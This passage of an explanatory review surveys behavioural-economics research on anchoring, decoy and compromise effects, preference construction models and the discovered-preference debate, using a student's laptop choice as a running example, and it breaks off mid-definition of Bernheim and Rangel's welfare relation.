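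Later work supports a position between the two teams. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) used the same form of question as the 2003 experiment and found a weaker effect. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results from studies of all kinds of anchoring. The average effect was large (Hedges' *g* of 0.825, a measure close to Cohen's *d*) and stayed large after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect was smaller or absent when the starting number was random or when people had money at stake. The 2003 experiment had both features, so the overall average is a poor guide to it.

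On this evidence, a number that people know is random shifts real bids by tens of percent at most, and perhaps not at all.

### Estimates of facts are a separate case

Most research on anchoring concerns factual estimates. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number the wheel showed. They then asked for an estimate. People who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates.

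This kind of anchoring has replicated very well. The Many Labs project found larger effects than the original studies had, and Weber and Röseler (2025) call anchoring of numerical estimates very robust. But the Many Labs questions gave people true information, such as that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, or less than 6,000, and someone who doesn't know the distance should use that information.

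Factual questions also have right answers, so an anchored estimate is an error, whereas a bid for a bottle of wine has no right answer. The strong evidence of anchoring on factual questions therefore can't make up for the weaker evidence on prices. It is still a reason for caution about the student's budget. If her limit came from an advertisement, the ad may have anchored her or taught her roughly what a decent laptop costs.

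### A third option that hardly anyone chooses

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. One of their problems offered a choice between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes' drive away and a three-star restaurant five minutes away. They then added a four-star restaurant 35 minutes away. The new restaurant is worse than the five-star one on both counts, but it has more stars than the three-star one. Such an option is called a decoy because it is clearly worse than one option (the target) but not the other (the competitor). Adding a decoy tended to increase the share of people who chose the target.

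Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. Here the third option isn't inferior, only more extreme, and it makes one of the original options the middle one. People then tend to favour the middle. In 1992 Simonson and Tversky published examples of both effects, giving one group two options and another group three:

| Options | Share with two options | Share with three options |
|---|---|---|
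| **Attraction** | | |
| $6 in cash | 64% | 52% |
| Elegant Cross pen | 36% | 46% |
| Less attractive pen (decoy) | not offered | 2% |
| **Compromise** | | |
| Minolta camera at $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Minolta camera at $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Minolta camera at $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Almost nobody chose the second pen, but the share choosing the first was ten points higher when the second was offered. The groups had just over 100 people each, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in fifteen, so the experiment illustrates the effect clearly but is weak evidence for it on its own.

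The results conflict with regularity, the principle that adding an option to a set can't increase the share of people who choose an option already in it. Regularity holds if every person has a fixed ranking and always picks the highest-ranked option available. Anyone who picks the Cross pen from three options then ranks it above both the cash and the other pen, so they must also pick it when the only alternative is cash. The share choosing the pen from three options therefore can't be larger than the share choosing it from two, yet 46% chose it from three and 36% from two.

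Regularity is a weaker requirement than independence of irrelevant alternatives, the formal name for invariance across sets of options. Choices that violate regularity always violate independence too, but the reverse isn't true.

No set of fixed rankings can explain the rise in the $240 camera's share when the $470 camera was added, but that rise was only seven points. Fixed rankings could explain the rest of the change only if many people preferred the $470 camera to the other two but the $170 camera to the $240 one, which seems unlikely. If the people who chose the $470 camera would otherwise have chosen the $240 one, the $170 camera should have kept its 50% share, but it fell to 22%.

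### The dispute of 2014

The economist Geoffrey Castillo reports that later researchers found the attraction effect in choices of consumer products, job candidates, medication and investments, and also in birds, bees and frogs. But many experiments with people described each option as a pair of numbers, such as a price and a quality rating out of 100, and shoppers rarely see products that way.

In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the effect may be confined to such descriptions. It typically didn't occur when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. Even one feature that people had to judge by eye usually removed it. In the same journal issue, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce the effect gave a reliable result, and that it was particularly unlikely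 to occur with pictures or realistic verbal descriptions.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that they had designed their experiment to test a principle of rational choice, and that one sound violation is enough to show the principle can fail. They also argued that the effect requires people to be close to indifferent between the target and the competitor, because a decoy can't overcome a strong preference, and to notice that the decoy is worse than the target. Noticing this is easy with two columns of numbers and hard with two photographs.

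The two sides disagree less about the data than about its importance. The failures to reproduce the decoy effect with pictures matter a great deal for whether supermarkets can use decoys to sell more. Assistants, however, often reply with a table of prices, weights and battery life, which is the kind of description that favours the effect. The student also has no strong preference that a decoy would have to overcome.

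### Newer tests, including real products

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, fixed their methods and had a journal review them before collecting data, which makes selective reporting harder. They found a robust attraction effect across their conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics, but not on whether the display grouped the information by product or by feature. Results from tests that ask people to compare shapes by eye remain inconsistent, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), and some tests have found the reverse effect.

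Reversals also happen with products. In one experiment reported in *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* (2023), Hayes found that adding a decoy to a small set of consumer products made people more likely to choose the competitor. This may be because a poor option makes a similar but better one look worse by association. Correcting a score for a decoy's influence therefore requires knowing whether the decoy made people more or less likely to choose the similar option.

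Fewer researchers have used real products with real consequences. Canty, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Caffeine's complex influence on the attraction effect*, did so in three double-blind experiments. Coffee influenced how strongly people preferred the target, but the results were mixed. On an online subscription service, experimenters encouraged randomly selected creators to add a decoy plan, and sales rose significantly. This shows that decoys can matter when people spend their own money, although the extra sales could have come from new customers as well as from people switching plans. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, note that relatively few studies have looked for decoy effects outside the laboratory.

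Suppose the student's assistant adds a third $850 laptop that weighs 1.3 kg and runs for seven hours. It is heavier than the 1.1 kg laptop and has a shorter battery life, but it is lighter than the 1.7 kg one, so it is a decoy for the 1.1 kg laptop. If the third laptop instead weighed 1.8 kg and ran for thirteen hours, it would be a decoy for the 1.7 kg one. A 2.3 kg laptop that runs for twenty-two hours would make the 1.7 kg one the middle option without being a decoy. All three lists include the two laptops she was choosing between and answer her request equally well.

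## How does a preference get constructed?

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people arrive at an answer, and of why a reworded question, a starting number or a third laptop can change it. This section compares those accounts using the student's two laptops. The table gives each laptop invented scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| | Lightness | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop A (1.1 kg, eight hours) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
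| Laptop B (1.7 kg, fifteen hours) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

### Trading accuracy for effort

The most thorough way to choose is weighted adding. The student gives each feature a weight for how much it matters to her, multiplies each score by its weight, and picks the laptop with the higher total. If she gives lightness a weight of 0.4 and battery life 0.6, A gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 and B gets 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66, so she picks B. If she is in a hurry, she may skip the weights and add the scores. A then gets 1.3 and B gets 1.2, so she picks A.

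Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, explained such shortcuts as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. For two laptops with two features, weighted adding takes about thirteen steps, and picking the laptop that is better on the more important feature takes about six. For eight laptops with eight features, weighted adding takes about 200 steps and the shortcut about 30.

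They then ran ten methods on computer-generated problems and scored each method's accuracy from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (choosing as weighted adding would). When the features had similar weights, adding the scores without weights reached 0.89 with about half the effort of weighted adding. When the weights varied widely, looking only at the most important feature reached about 0.90 with 40% of the effort. No shortcut did well on every type of problem. When the number of steps was severely limited, weighted adding scored 0.2 in one type of problem because it ran out of steps before covering all the options.

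To see whether people adapt in the same way, Payne and colleagues gave 16 undergraduates 40 choices among gambles on a computer that hid each number until the student pointed at it. With a 15-second limit, students looked at about half as many numbers and spent less time on each. They also compared gambles one feature at a time slightly more often, though this change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same shift was much clearer when one outcome was far more likely than the others. Having one very likely outcome changes which shortcuts are accurate but not how much effort they take, so the students seem to have cared about accuracy as well as effort.

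People don't always adapt well. *When time is money* describes experiments in which delay reduced what people could win, and those told to aim for accuracy had lower expected winnings than those told to save effort. Shortcuts may also be rare in simple choices. *Establishing the relevance of noncompensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* re-analysed a large Dutch survey and found that versions of weighted adding explained most answers, while rules that ignore some of the information explained very few. The study inferred people's methods from their choices alone and recommended repeating the analysis on more complicated choices, where shortcuts would save more effort.

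This account allows for a settled preference, because accuracy has to be measured against some standard. Payne and colleagues used weighted adding as the standard in the simulation and average winnings in the experiment. If the student really has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, picking A in a hurry is an error that more time should correct.

### Weights that change with the task

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that the weight people give each attribute of an option depends on the task. One problem was about road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% picked the one that saved more lives.

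In a task called matching, other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Someone who writes $40 million for the first programme must prefer the second when the first costs its real price of $55 million. Only 4% gave an answer that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

Tversky and colleagues' explanation is that people give the more important feature more weight when choosing than when matching. Someone can choose by reasoning that lives matter more than money, but to fill in a missing cost they have to decide how much more.

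A small change in the weights can reverse the choice between the two laptops. If *w* is the weight on lightness and 1 − *w* is the weight on battery life, A's total is 0.4 + 0.5*w* and B's is 0.9 − 0.6*w*. The totals are equal when 1.1*w* = 0.5, which happens at *w* ≈ 0.45. A has the higher total only when *w* is above that value.

| Invented weight on lightness | A's total | B's total | Preferred laptop |
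|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.54 | A |
| about 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.63 | neither |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |

Suppose the student considers lightness more important. She may give it a weight of 0.6 when she chooses and 0.4 when she works out what each machine is worth to her. She would then pick A but name a higher price for B, without making a mistake in either calculation.

A similar idea explains the preference reversals with gambles. People answer a pricing question in dollars, so they give the dollar amounts more weight than they do when choosing between gambles.

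Later researchers agreed that the task matters but disagreed about how. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the change to the task's purpose: the most important feature counts for more when people are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments in which people either rated gambles for attractiveness or gave buying prices for them. The two tasks produced different rankings, but the results didn't fit contingent weighting. Mellers and colleagues concluded that people use a different process for each task, rather than the same process with different weights. Selart, in *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*, compared several explanations and found that none was sufficient alone.

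If the process itself changes, it becomes harder to work out from an answer what a person wants. A researcher who knew how much the weights shift could correct for the shift, but a rating and a price may not share a set of weights.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

Contingent weighting doesn't explain where the weights come from. In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan traced them to memory with query theory. They proposed that people value something by silently asking themselves questions, such as what is good about owning it and what is bad about it. People answer these questions one at a time, in an order that depends on the situation. The first question brings up more reasons than the second, partly because answering it interferes with recalling answers to the next.

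Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than others would pay for it. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. They suggested instead that owners first think of reasons to keep the object, whereas people who don't own it first think of reasons to keep their money.

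To check this, they had people list their thoughts while deciding on a value, then scored the order of those thoughts. Someone who lists every reason for owning the object before any reason against scores 1, someone who does the opposite scores −1, and an even mixture scores 0. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both groups tended to start with the object's good points, but sellers more strongly.

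A difference in order could result from the price someone already has in mind, so the researchers also changed the order themselves. When people started with the question they would normally have left until second, for example when sellers thought first about the object's drawbacks, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. Sellers still had to give up an object they owned, so loss aversion alone doesn't explain the change.

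Other processes may contribute to the gap. Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson, in *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, recorded how people searched for information before choosing. They concluded that people first register losses directly, and that one-sided comparisons then distort how they value each feature. Bargaining may also contribute. *What Can I Get For It?* (2011) re-analysed seven experiments and found that people who put a low value on an object when choosing between it and money asked proportionally more when selling it, perhaps because people consider what deal they might get as well as what the object is worth to them. The student's "under $900" could likewise be an opening offer.

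### Sampling evidence until one option is far enough ahead

Another family of models treats a decision as a process that unfolds over time. A well-known example is decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. The person's attention moves between features, each moment of attention adds evidence for one option, and the person stops when one option is far enough ahead. Here is a simplified version using the laptop scores:

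1. At each moment the student thinks about either lightness or battery life.
2. A moment spent on lightness moves A ahead by 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. A moment spent on battery life moves B ahead by 0.5.
3. She picks whichever laptop first builds up a lead as large as her threshold.

In this version, a feature's weight is the share of her attention it gets. The table shows how often she would pick A, given invented thresholds and attention shares.

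| Share of attention on lightness | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 76% |
| 40% | 40% | 36% |

With a threshold of 0.5, she chooses on her first thought. With a threshold of 1, she thinks for longer, and her choices become more consistent as long as her attention is divided in the same way. Even so, with 60% of her attention on lightness, she would pick B about a quarter of the time. Thinking for longer also makes her more sensitive to whatever directs her attention. A reply that shifts her attention from lightness to battery life now changes her chance of picking A by 40 percentage points, compared with 20 at the lower threshold.

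In 2001 Robert Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend extended the theory to three options. In their model, similar options compete more strongly, and an option that is doing badly boosts a better option that resembles it, so the effect of a decoy takes time to build up. Jonathan Pettibone reported in 2012 that both the attraction effect and the compromise effect grew as people had more time, as the model predicts. If decoys affected people because they were rushing, the effects should have shrunk with more time.

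### Learning something from the question

Wording and menus can change which method people use or what they think about, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that they also often give people information. For example, a patient who has never heard of a treatment may learn something from a doctor's decision to mention survival rather than mortality, and can reasonably change their preference in response. On this view, people can construct preferences without being irrational, and the important question is whether the new preference follows sensibly from the new beliefs.

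The argument depends on speakers choosing their words for a reason. In experiments by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, people were more likely to describe a four-ounce cup containing two ounces of water as "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. People were also more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survived with it than with the old treatment. Later experiments reproduced the general pattern, although almost no participants said the starting point had influenced their words.

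Listeners infer that a treatment is relatively effective when they hear its survival rate, and that a basketball player is above average when they hear how many shots he made rather than missed. Leong and colleagues (2017) found that these inferences alone were enough to produce a framing effect, and that blocking them made the effect smaller.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. They say a framing effect counts as irrational only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between the two descriptions.

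McKenzie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. When they asked people to set their state's organ donation policy, those who were willing to donate were much more likely to make donation the default. Other people who learned that officials had made donation the default inferred that the officials favoured it. About a third of the students they surveyed were unsure whether they wanted to be donors, so a recommendation could be useful to them.

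The set of options people see can also give them information. In one of Hsee's 1996 experiments, people proposed salaries for one or both of two programmers who used a fictional computer language. One had a better grade average but had written only 10 programs, and the other had written 70. Among people who saw only one candidate, the one with better grades received higher offers. People who saw both offered more to the one with more experience.

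In 2014, Sher and McKenzie repeated the problem and asked people how many programs a typical applicant would have written. The estimates depended on which candidates people had seen. They then gave those estimates to new participants, each of whom judged a single candidate, and the same reversal appeared. This suggests that seeing two candidates had taught people what counts as a lot of experience, rather than changing how much they cared about it.

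Drazen Prelec and colleagues tested decoys and compromises in a similar way in 1997. They asked people how their tastes compared with other people's and how good each product was for its type. From these answers they calculated how much a third product should affect a reasonable person's choice. A week later the same people chose between the products. The third product affected their choices somewhat more than predicted, but what people could reasonably infer from it accounted for most of the effect.

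### Where the information account runs out

The information account works best when people know little about the options and someone with relevant knowledge chose the words or the menu. It doesn't easily explain preference reversals with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could see every probability and payoff, so they learned nothing new about the bets from being asked for a price. The account also can't explain why bids would follow a number that people know is random, though the evidence for that effect is much weaker. McKenzie and colleagues mention Mandel's separate rational explanation of the disease problem, but the test with the word "exactly" is evidence against it.

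In an experiment, the researcher picks the wording at random, so a participant who infers that "90% survival" means a better treatment is following a usually good rule where it gives the wrong answer. Similarly, if an assistant describes every laptop's battery as lasting "all day", the phrase doesn't help the student compare laptops, but she may assume that it does. McKenzie and colleagues add that such cues may backfire when people distrust the motives of whoever chose them.

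The older explanation of attribute framing is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) still present association and inference as competing explanations of the ground beef result. Leong notes a third explanation, query theory, in which people who read "lean" think of the meat's good points first and so think of more of them. Since blocking people's inferences reduced framing effects but did not remove them, more than one explanation may be right.

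### When should a stated want be stable?

Suppose the student gets another hour to think. If she originally used a shortcut, her answer should move toward the one that weighted adding gives, and stay there. If her weights depend on the task, the hour won't stop her from choosing A and pricing B higher. Query theory implies that extra time helps mainly if she uses it to recall the reasons that her first thoughts kept her from recalling. In a sampling model, her answers will be more consistent from day to day but still depend on what directs her attention.

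Giving her facts should instead make her less sensitive to wording. McKenzie and colleagues note that someone who knows the standard treatment has an 85% survival rate won't care much whether a new one is described as having 80% survival or 20% mortality. Likewise, if she knows how long most laptops run, "all day" should hardly sway her. Facts do less to prevent preference reversals caused by the task, because the people who priced the gambles already had all the facts.

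Stability also depends on the options. Suppose laptop A had a longer-lasting battery and scored 0.8 instead of 0.4 on battery life. She would then pick B only if she gave lightness a weight below about 0.14, for example by comparing battery life alone. Adding the scores without weights favours A by 1.7 to 1.2, and a moment spent thinking about battery life shifts the comparison towards B by only 0.1. She would be just as unsure how much lightness matters to her, but she would pick A under nearly every way of asking.

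## Are there stable preferences underneath?

A student who picks the light laptop after one reply and the long-lasting one after another may still have a settled preference that she hasn't worked out yet. Many economists explain unstable answers this way. They accept the experimental results but point out that the participants were doing something unfamiliar, often for small rewards, and rarely learned whether they had chosen well.

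Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions don't necessarily reveal them. On this view, biases can influence anyone who faces a new task, but with enough incentive and practice, people make considered choices that reflect their stable preferences.

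If people discover their preferences, different fair routes should lead them to the same preference, just as every sound method of multiplying 17 by 24 gives the same answer. A fair route gives a person accurate information and time to think, and doesn't push her towards one option. If people construct their preferences, fair routes may lead to different preferences without anyone having made a mistake. They may also lead to the same one, for example because both draw attention to the same feature, so agreement between two routes doesn't prove that the preference existed beforehand.

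Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish two kinds of learning that can come from practice. Institutional learning is about the circumstances of the choice, and value learning is about one's own tastes. A bidder who misunderstood an auction only needs someone to explain the rules, but a student who has never carried a 1.7 kg laptop around all day still has to learn how much the weight bothers her.

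Kahneman objected to Plott's approach in a published comment. He thought it was a mistake to use psychology to explain only errors, as if rational choices needed no psychological explanation. For example, people overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge distance. A psychologist who studied only illusions would miss that blur also helps people judge distances correctly. Likewise, if the student gives the same answer twice, we still need to know what produced it before we can call it her underlying preference.

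### What experience changes

The best-known evidence for Plott's side comes from the economist John List's field experiments among sportscard collectors. In one, published in 2003, he gave people one of two collectors' items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have wanted to swap. Ordinary collectors swapped less than a quarter of the time, but professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe the same pattern in prices, with the gap between buying and selling prices smallest among the people with the most trading experience.

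Experience didn't remove every anomaly. Loomes and colleagues also cite a 2002 study in which List found that professional dealers could value a larger set of cards below a smaller one, even though the larger set included every card in the smaller one.

Other economists used losses to teach people consistency. In 1990 Chu and Chu took people whose prices contradicted their choices through cycles of trades that lost them money, much like the dealer's trades described earlier. People quickly stopped contradicting themselves, and the lesson carried over to new bets. Later experimenters found that it even carried over to hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, and that people could learn it from hearing about the trades without losing anything. People changed mainly by putting lower prices on the $ bet. This shows that people can learn to avoid a trap, but not that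 the lower price was closer to what they had wanted all along. Loomes and colleagues add that outside the laboratory, such transparent traps occur mostly in confidence tricks.

They therefore studied what bidders could learn from an ordinary market. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a bidder, and she bids £5. If the price is £4, she buys the bet for more than it is worth to her and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, she gets a bargain, and if it is £6, she buys nothing. She doesn't learn that her bid was too high in either of these cases, because the market corrects only mistakes that cost people money.

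In their experiment, 175 students in groups of five or seven bought and sold a P bet and a $ bet over six rounds, and the middle bid set the price. At the end they chose between the two bets. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and by the sixth round it was no longer statistically detectable among the traders who set the price. That is what Plott would predict. But preference reversals hardly changed:

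| Prices from | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 people | 10 people |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 people | 19 people |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 people | 10 people |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 people | 12 people |

The total number of reversals rose slightly for both kinds of price. Practice made the selling reversals less lopsided, but it didn't make people's prices consistent with their choices. Sugden reports that in his other experiments with colleagues, departures from standard theory also often persisted through repeated practice with real incentives.

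### Thirty-two separate markets

Practice can make people consistent whether they are discovering a preference or constructing one. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to give similar people different kinds of practice and check whether they end up with the same preference. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, did this with 200 students and a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade.

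Each student tasted 30 ml of the liquid and then stated the payment they would need to drink another 60 ml. Tufano randomly divided the students into 32 markets and ran each market for six rounds. The middle asking price became the market price, and students who had asked for less drank the liquid and received that price.

Because Tufano assigned the students at random, the 32 markets should have contained similar mixtures of tastes. If practice helped students discover how much they disliked the drink, the average asking prices should have stayed similar across markets. If students were instead taking the last price as a cue, each market should have settled around its own price and the averages should have drifted apart.

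In the first round, the market a student was in accounted for 17% of the variation in asking prices, close to the 16% or so that chance alone would produce with 32 groups of this size. By the sixth round it accounted for 57%. Students' prices had moved closer to those of others in their own market, while the differences between markets had roughly tripled. Other people's prices had produced the mixture that Ariely and colleagues called coherent arbitrariness. A starting number that Tufano gave the students had no significant effect.

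Tufano also estimated that students closed about 77% of the gap between their asking price and the market price each round. That estimate is less convincing than the comparison between markets. A student who asks for too much by accident will probably ask for less next time even if she ignores the market, and the calculation may count this as movement towards the market price.

The result comes from one experiment with an unusual drink, and not everyone has found the same thing. Tufano notes that Braga and colleagues, in work published around the same time, found no significant evidence that earlier prices moved bids towards them. In auctions for sandwiches that might carry harmful bacteria, List and Jason Shogren found a small effect, which disappeared when people had more information about the food. People seem to rely on a price as a cue mainly when they have little other information.

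A defender of discovery could reply that six rounds weren't enough. According to *Preference Discovery*, people's choices can settle into a consistent ranking that isn't their true one, and the wrong ranking can last a lifetime. This is most likely with things they rarely encounter or expect to dislike. If so, people who reached different answers might have stopped looking too early. But this defence makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because agreement supports it and disagreement can be put down to too little experience. Plott's version is easier to test because he says incentives and practice should be enough for people to discover their preferences.

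Showing people both versions of a question is a quicker test. In a 2015 email to Sugden, Kahneman described trying this informally with two problems. In one, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash. Those who answered the ticket version first often switched from not buying a new ticket to buying one after hearing the cash version. Those who began with the cash version kept their decision to buy, so both groups tended to end at the same answer. With the disease problem, people who noticed their conflicting choices were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed more truly theirs. Kahneman gave no numbers, but his examples suggest that the same person may have an underlying preference on one question and none on another.

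### Simonson's pillow

In 2008 Itamar Simonson, who had reported the compromise effect, argued that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences. In the mid-1990s he had concluded that buyers often have no preferences at all (Stanford GSB, 2010). His 2008 article began with a pillow he had liked immediately, although he had already been satisfied with how he slept. He proposed that people have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them and can lie dormant until the right object appears. He also argued that laboratory tasks exaggerate how much people construct preferences, partly because people find it hard to judge an amount without something to compare it with.

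Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agreed that the field had overcorrected. They suggested that people's stable preferences usually concern broad qualities, such as comfort or speed, and that people translate these into preferences for particular features when they choose. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet food, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli as soon as she tastes both. A buyer may always have wanted a faster computer, but how much she values an extra processor core depends on the machines she is comparing. The student may have a lasting dislike of heavy bags without a fixed rate at which they would trade grams for hours.

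They also pointed out that menu effects depend on stable preferences. A decoy restaurant can make a better one look attractive only to someone who already prefers more stars and a shorter drive. One way to combine the stable and constructed parts is a formula that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

V is the value of option x when the person sees it in the set S, v(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the set, g(x, S) is the part that does, and θ is the weight on g. With a weight of 0.4 on lightness, the student's stable value is 0.60 for laptop A and 0.66 for B. Suppose the list she sees includes a decoy that makes g 0.2 for A and 0 for B. If θ is 0.1, A rises to 0.62 and she still picks B. If θ is 0.5, A rises to 0.70 and she switches. On this account she has a real preference for B in both cases, but the decoy's effect outweighs it when θ is 0.5.

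The formula can fit people's choices without describing how they think, so a good fit doesn't prove that anyone has a stored v. Kivetz and colleagues conceded that researchers couldn't easily test whether a choice came from an inherent preference. Simonson may have liked the pillow because it awakened such a preference, or because of something in the shop that he didn't notice. Kivetz and colleagues added that a person who keeps facing the same context may construct the same preference every time, which would look like stability.

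Bettman, Luce and Payne defended the constructive view in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argued that theories of construction had always allowed for stable preferences, that Simonson's term "inherent" was unclear, and that researchers would learn more by studying what makes preferences stable. They also argued that context can influence how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to. Simonson's continued liking for the pillow at home would therefore not show where that liking came from.

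Simonson and Aner Sela later compared identical twins with fraternal twins. If identical twins are more alike in some taste, the taste is probably partly inherited. They found this pattern for liking chocolate and jazz, and for the tendency to choose the middle option in a set. A stable disposition can thus make someone's choice depend on the menu.

### Stable over time, but not across measures

Inherent preferences should last for weeks or years. In one set of experiments, people's preferences for individual features shifted during a choice to support the option they were coming to favour. When they faced the same choice six to eight weeks later, their preferences had returned to near the original levels, then shifted again to support whichever option they picked the second time. This suggests that people have fairly stable baseline preferences, which they temporarily adjust while choosing.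 Simon et al. (2008) similarly concluded that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions.

Some constructed preferences outlast the choice that produced them. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports experiments in which a decoy changed how much weight people gave each feature, and the change persisted in a later choice. A researcher who saw only the later choice could easily have mistaken the decoy's influence for a stable preference.

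Much of the evidence over longer periods concerns risk preference, meaning how willing someone is to accept an uncertain outcome. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 39 measures of it to 1,507 adults and retested 109 of them after six months. Some measures asked people to describe themselves, some asked about risky habits such as smoking, and others had them choose between gambles or play games for money. The self-descriptions reflected a general willingness to take risks, which also showed up in people's habits. Scores for this general willingness correlated at about 0.85 over the six months. But the self-descriptions were only weakly related to people's choices in the gambles and games.

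In a 2018 review, the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch concluded that risk preferences are moderately stable, though less stable than standard economic theory assumes. She proposed treating them like personality traits. People roughly keep their place relative to others, while their own level can shift with age, stress or an economic crisis. Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from about 579,000 people. Self-reports were more stable over time than behaviour in experimental tasks, and the measures agreed poorly with one another.

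Stability over time therefore doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose that every month the student picks the light laptop when asked to choose, but names a higher price for the one with longer battery life when asked to price them. Her answers would be stable, but no single ranking would fit them. Repeating either question alone wouldn't reveal the problem, so a test of convergence has to vary the question as well as the date.

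### When to expect a settled want

In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about what people have in mind when someone asks what they value. The articulated values view, at one end, holds that people already have an answer to most questions, so a careful questioner only has to ask clearly. The basic values view, at the other end, holds that people have settled answers only to the most familiar questions and must infer the rest from a few broad principles. The partial perspectives view, in between, holds that people have a stable starting point but not a complete answer.

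Fischhoff listed conditions that favour articulated values, including familiar topics, simple and comparable consequences, personal experience of those consequences, and a familiar question format. The table combines conditions like these with the experimental evidence.

| | A settled want is more likely when | Construction is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | the person has made this choice often | the person is making it for the first time |
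| Feedback | past mistakes had a noticeable cost | nobody finds out how the choice turned out |
| Options | one is better on almost everything that matters | each gives up something important |
| Units | the person knows what counts as a lot | the numbers mean little without a comparison |
| Form of the question | the person has answered this kind before | it is unusual, such as setting a price on an annoying noise |
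| Roles | the person is choosing for one purpose | the person's roles conflict, such as parent and employee |

No single row settles whether people have stable preferences. List's dealers had plenty of experience and feedback but could still misjudge a set of cards, and after six rounds of practice, many of the students in Loomes and colleagues' study still gave prices that contradicted their choices.

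Parts of the student's request fall at different points in Fischhoff's range. She has managed money before, so her spending limit may be close to an articulated value. Her dislike of heavy bags is a partial perspective, because it leaves open how much battery life she would give up for a lighter machine. A benchmark that gives its simulated user a hidden answer to that question treats the answer as something she could discover. After carrying either laptop between lectures for three years, she may well have an answer when she needs to replace it.

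## What counts as the right outcome when a person's choices conflict?

Suppose the student would buy laptop A, which weighs 1.1 kg, after a reply that opens with weight, and laptop B, which runs for fifteen hours, after a reply that opens with battery life. Both replies list the same two laptops at $850, with correct figures. Whichever laptop she buys, she says afterwards that it was the one she wanted. A judge has to decide whether A was the right outcome.

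Economists face the same problem when they evaluate policies. They traditionally count people as better off when they get what they prefer, and infer those preferences from people's choices. When someone's choices conflict, this method gives two answers about what makes that person better off.

### Ranking only where her choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the guide to welfare but rely only on the consistent part of it. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options the person can choose from. The ancillary condition d, or frame, is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the outcome is, such as the order of the options. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations that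 the evaluator admits as evidence. They then define a relation P*:

x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G where both x and y are available.

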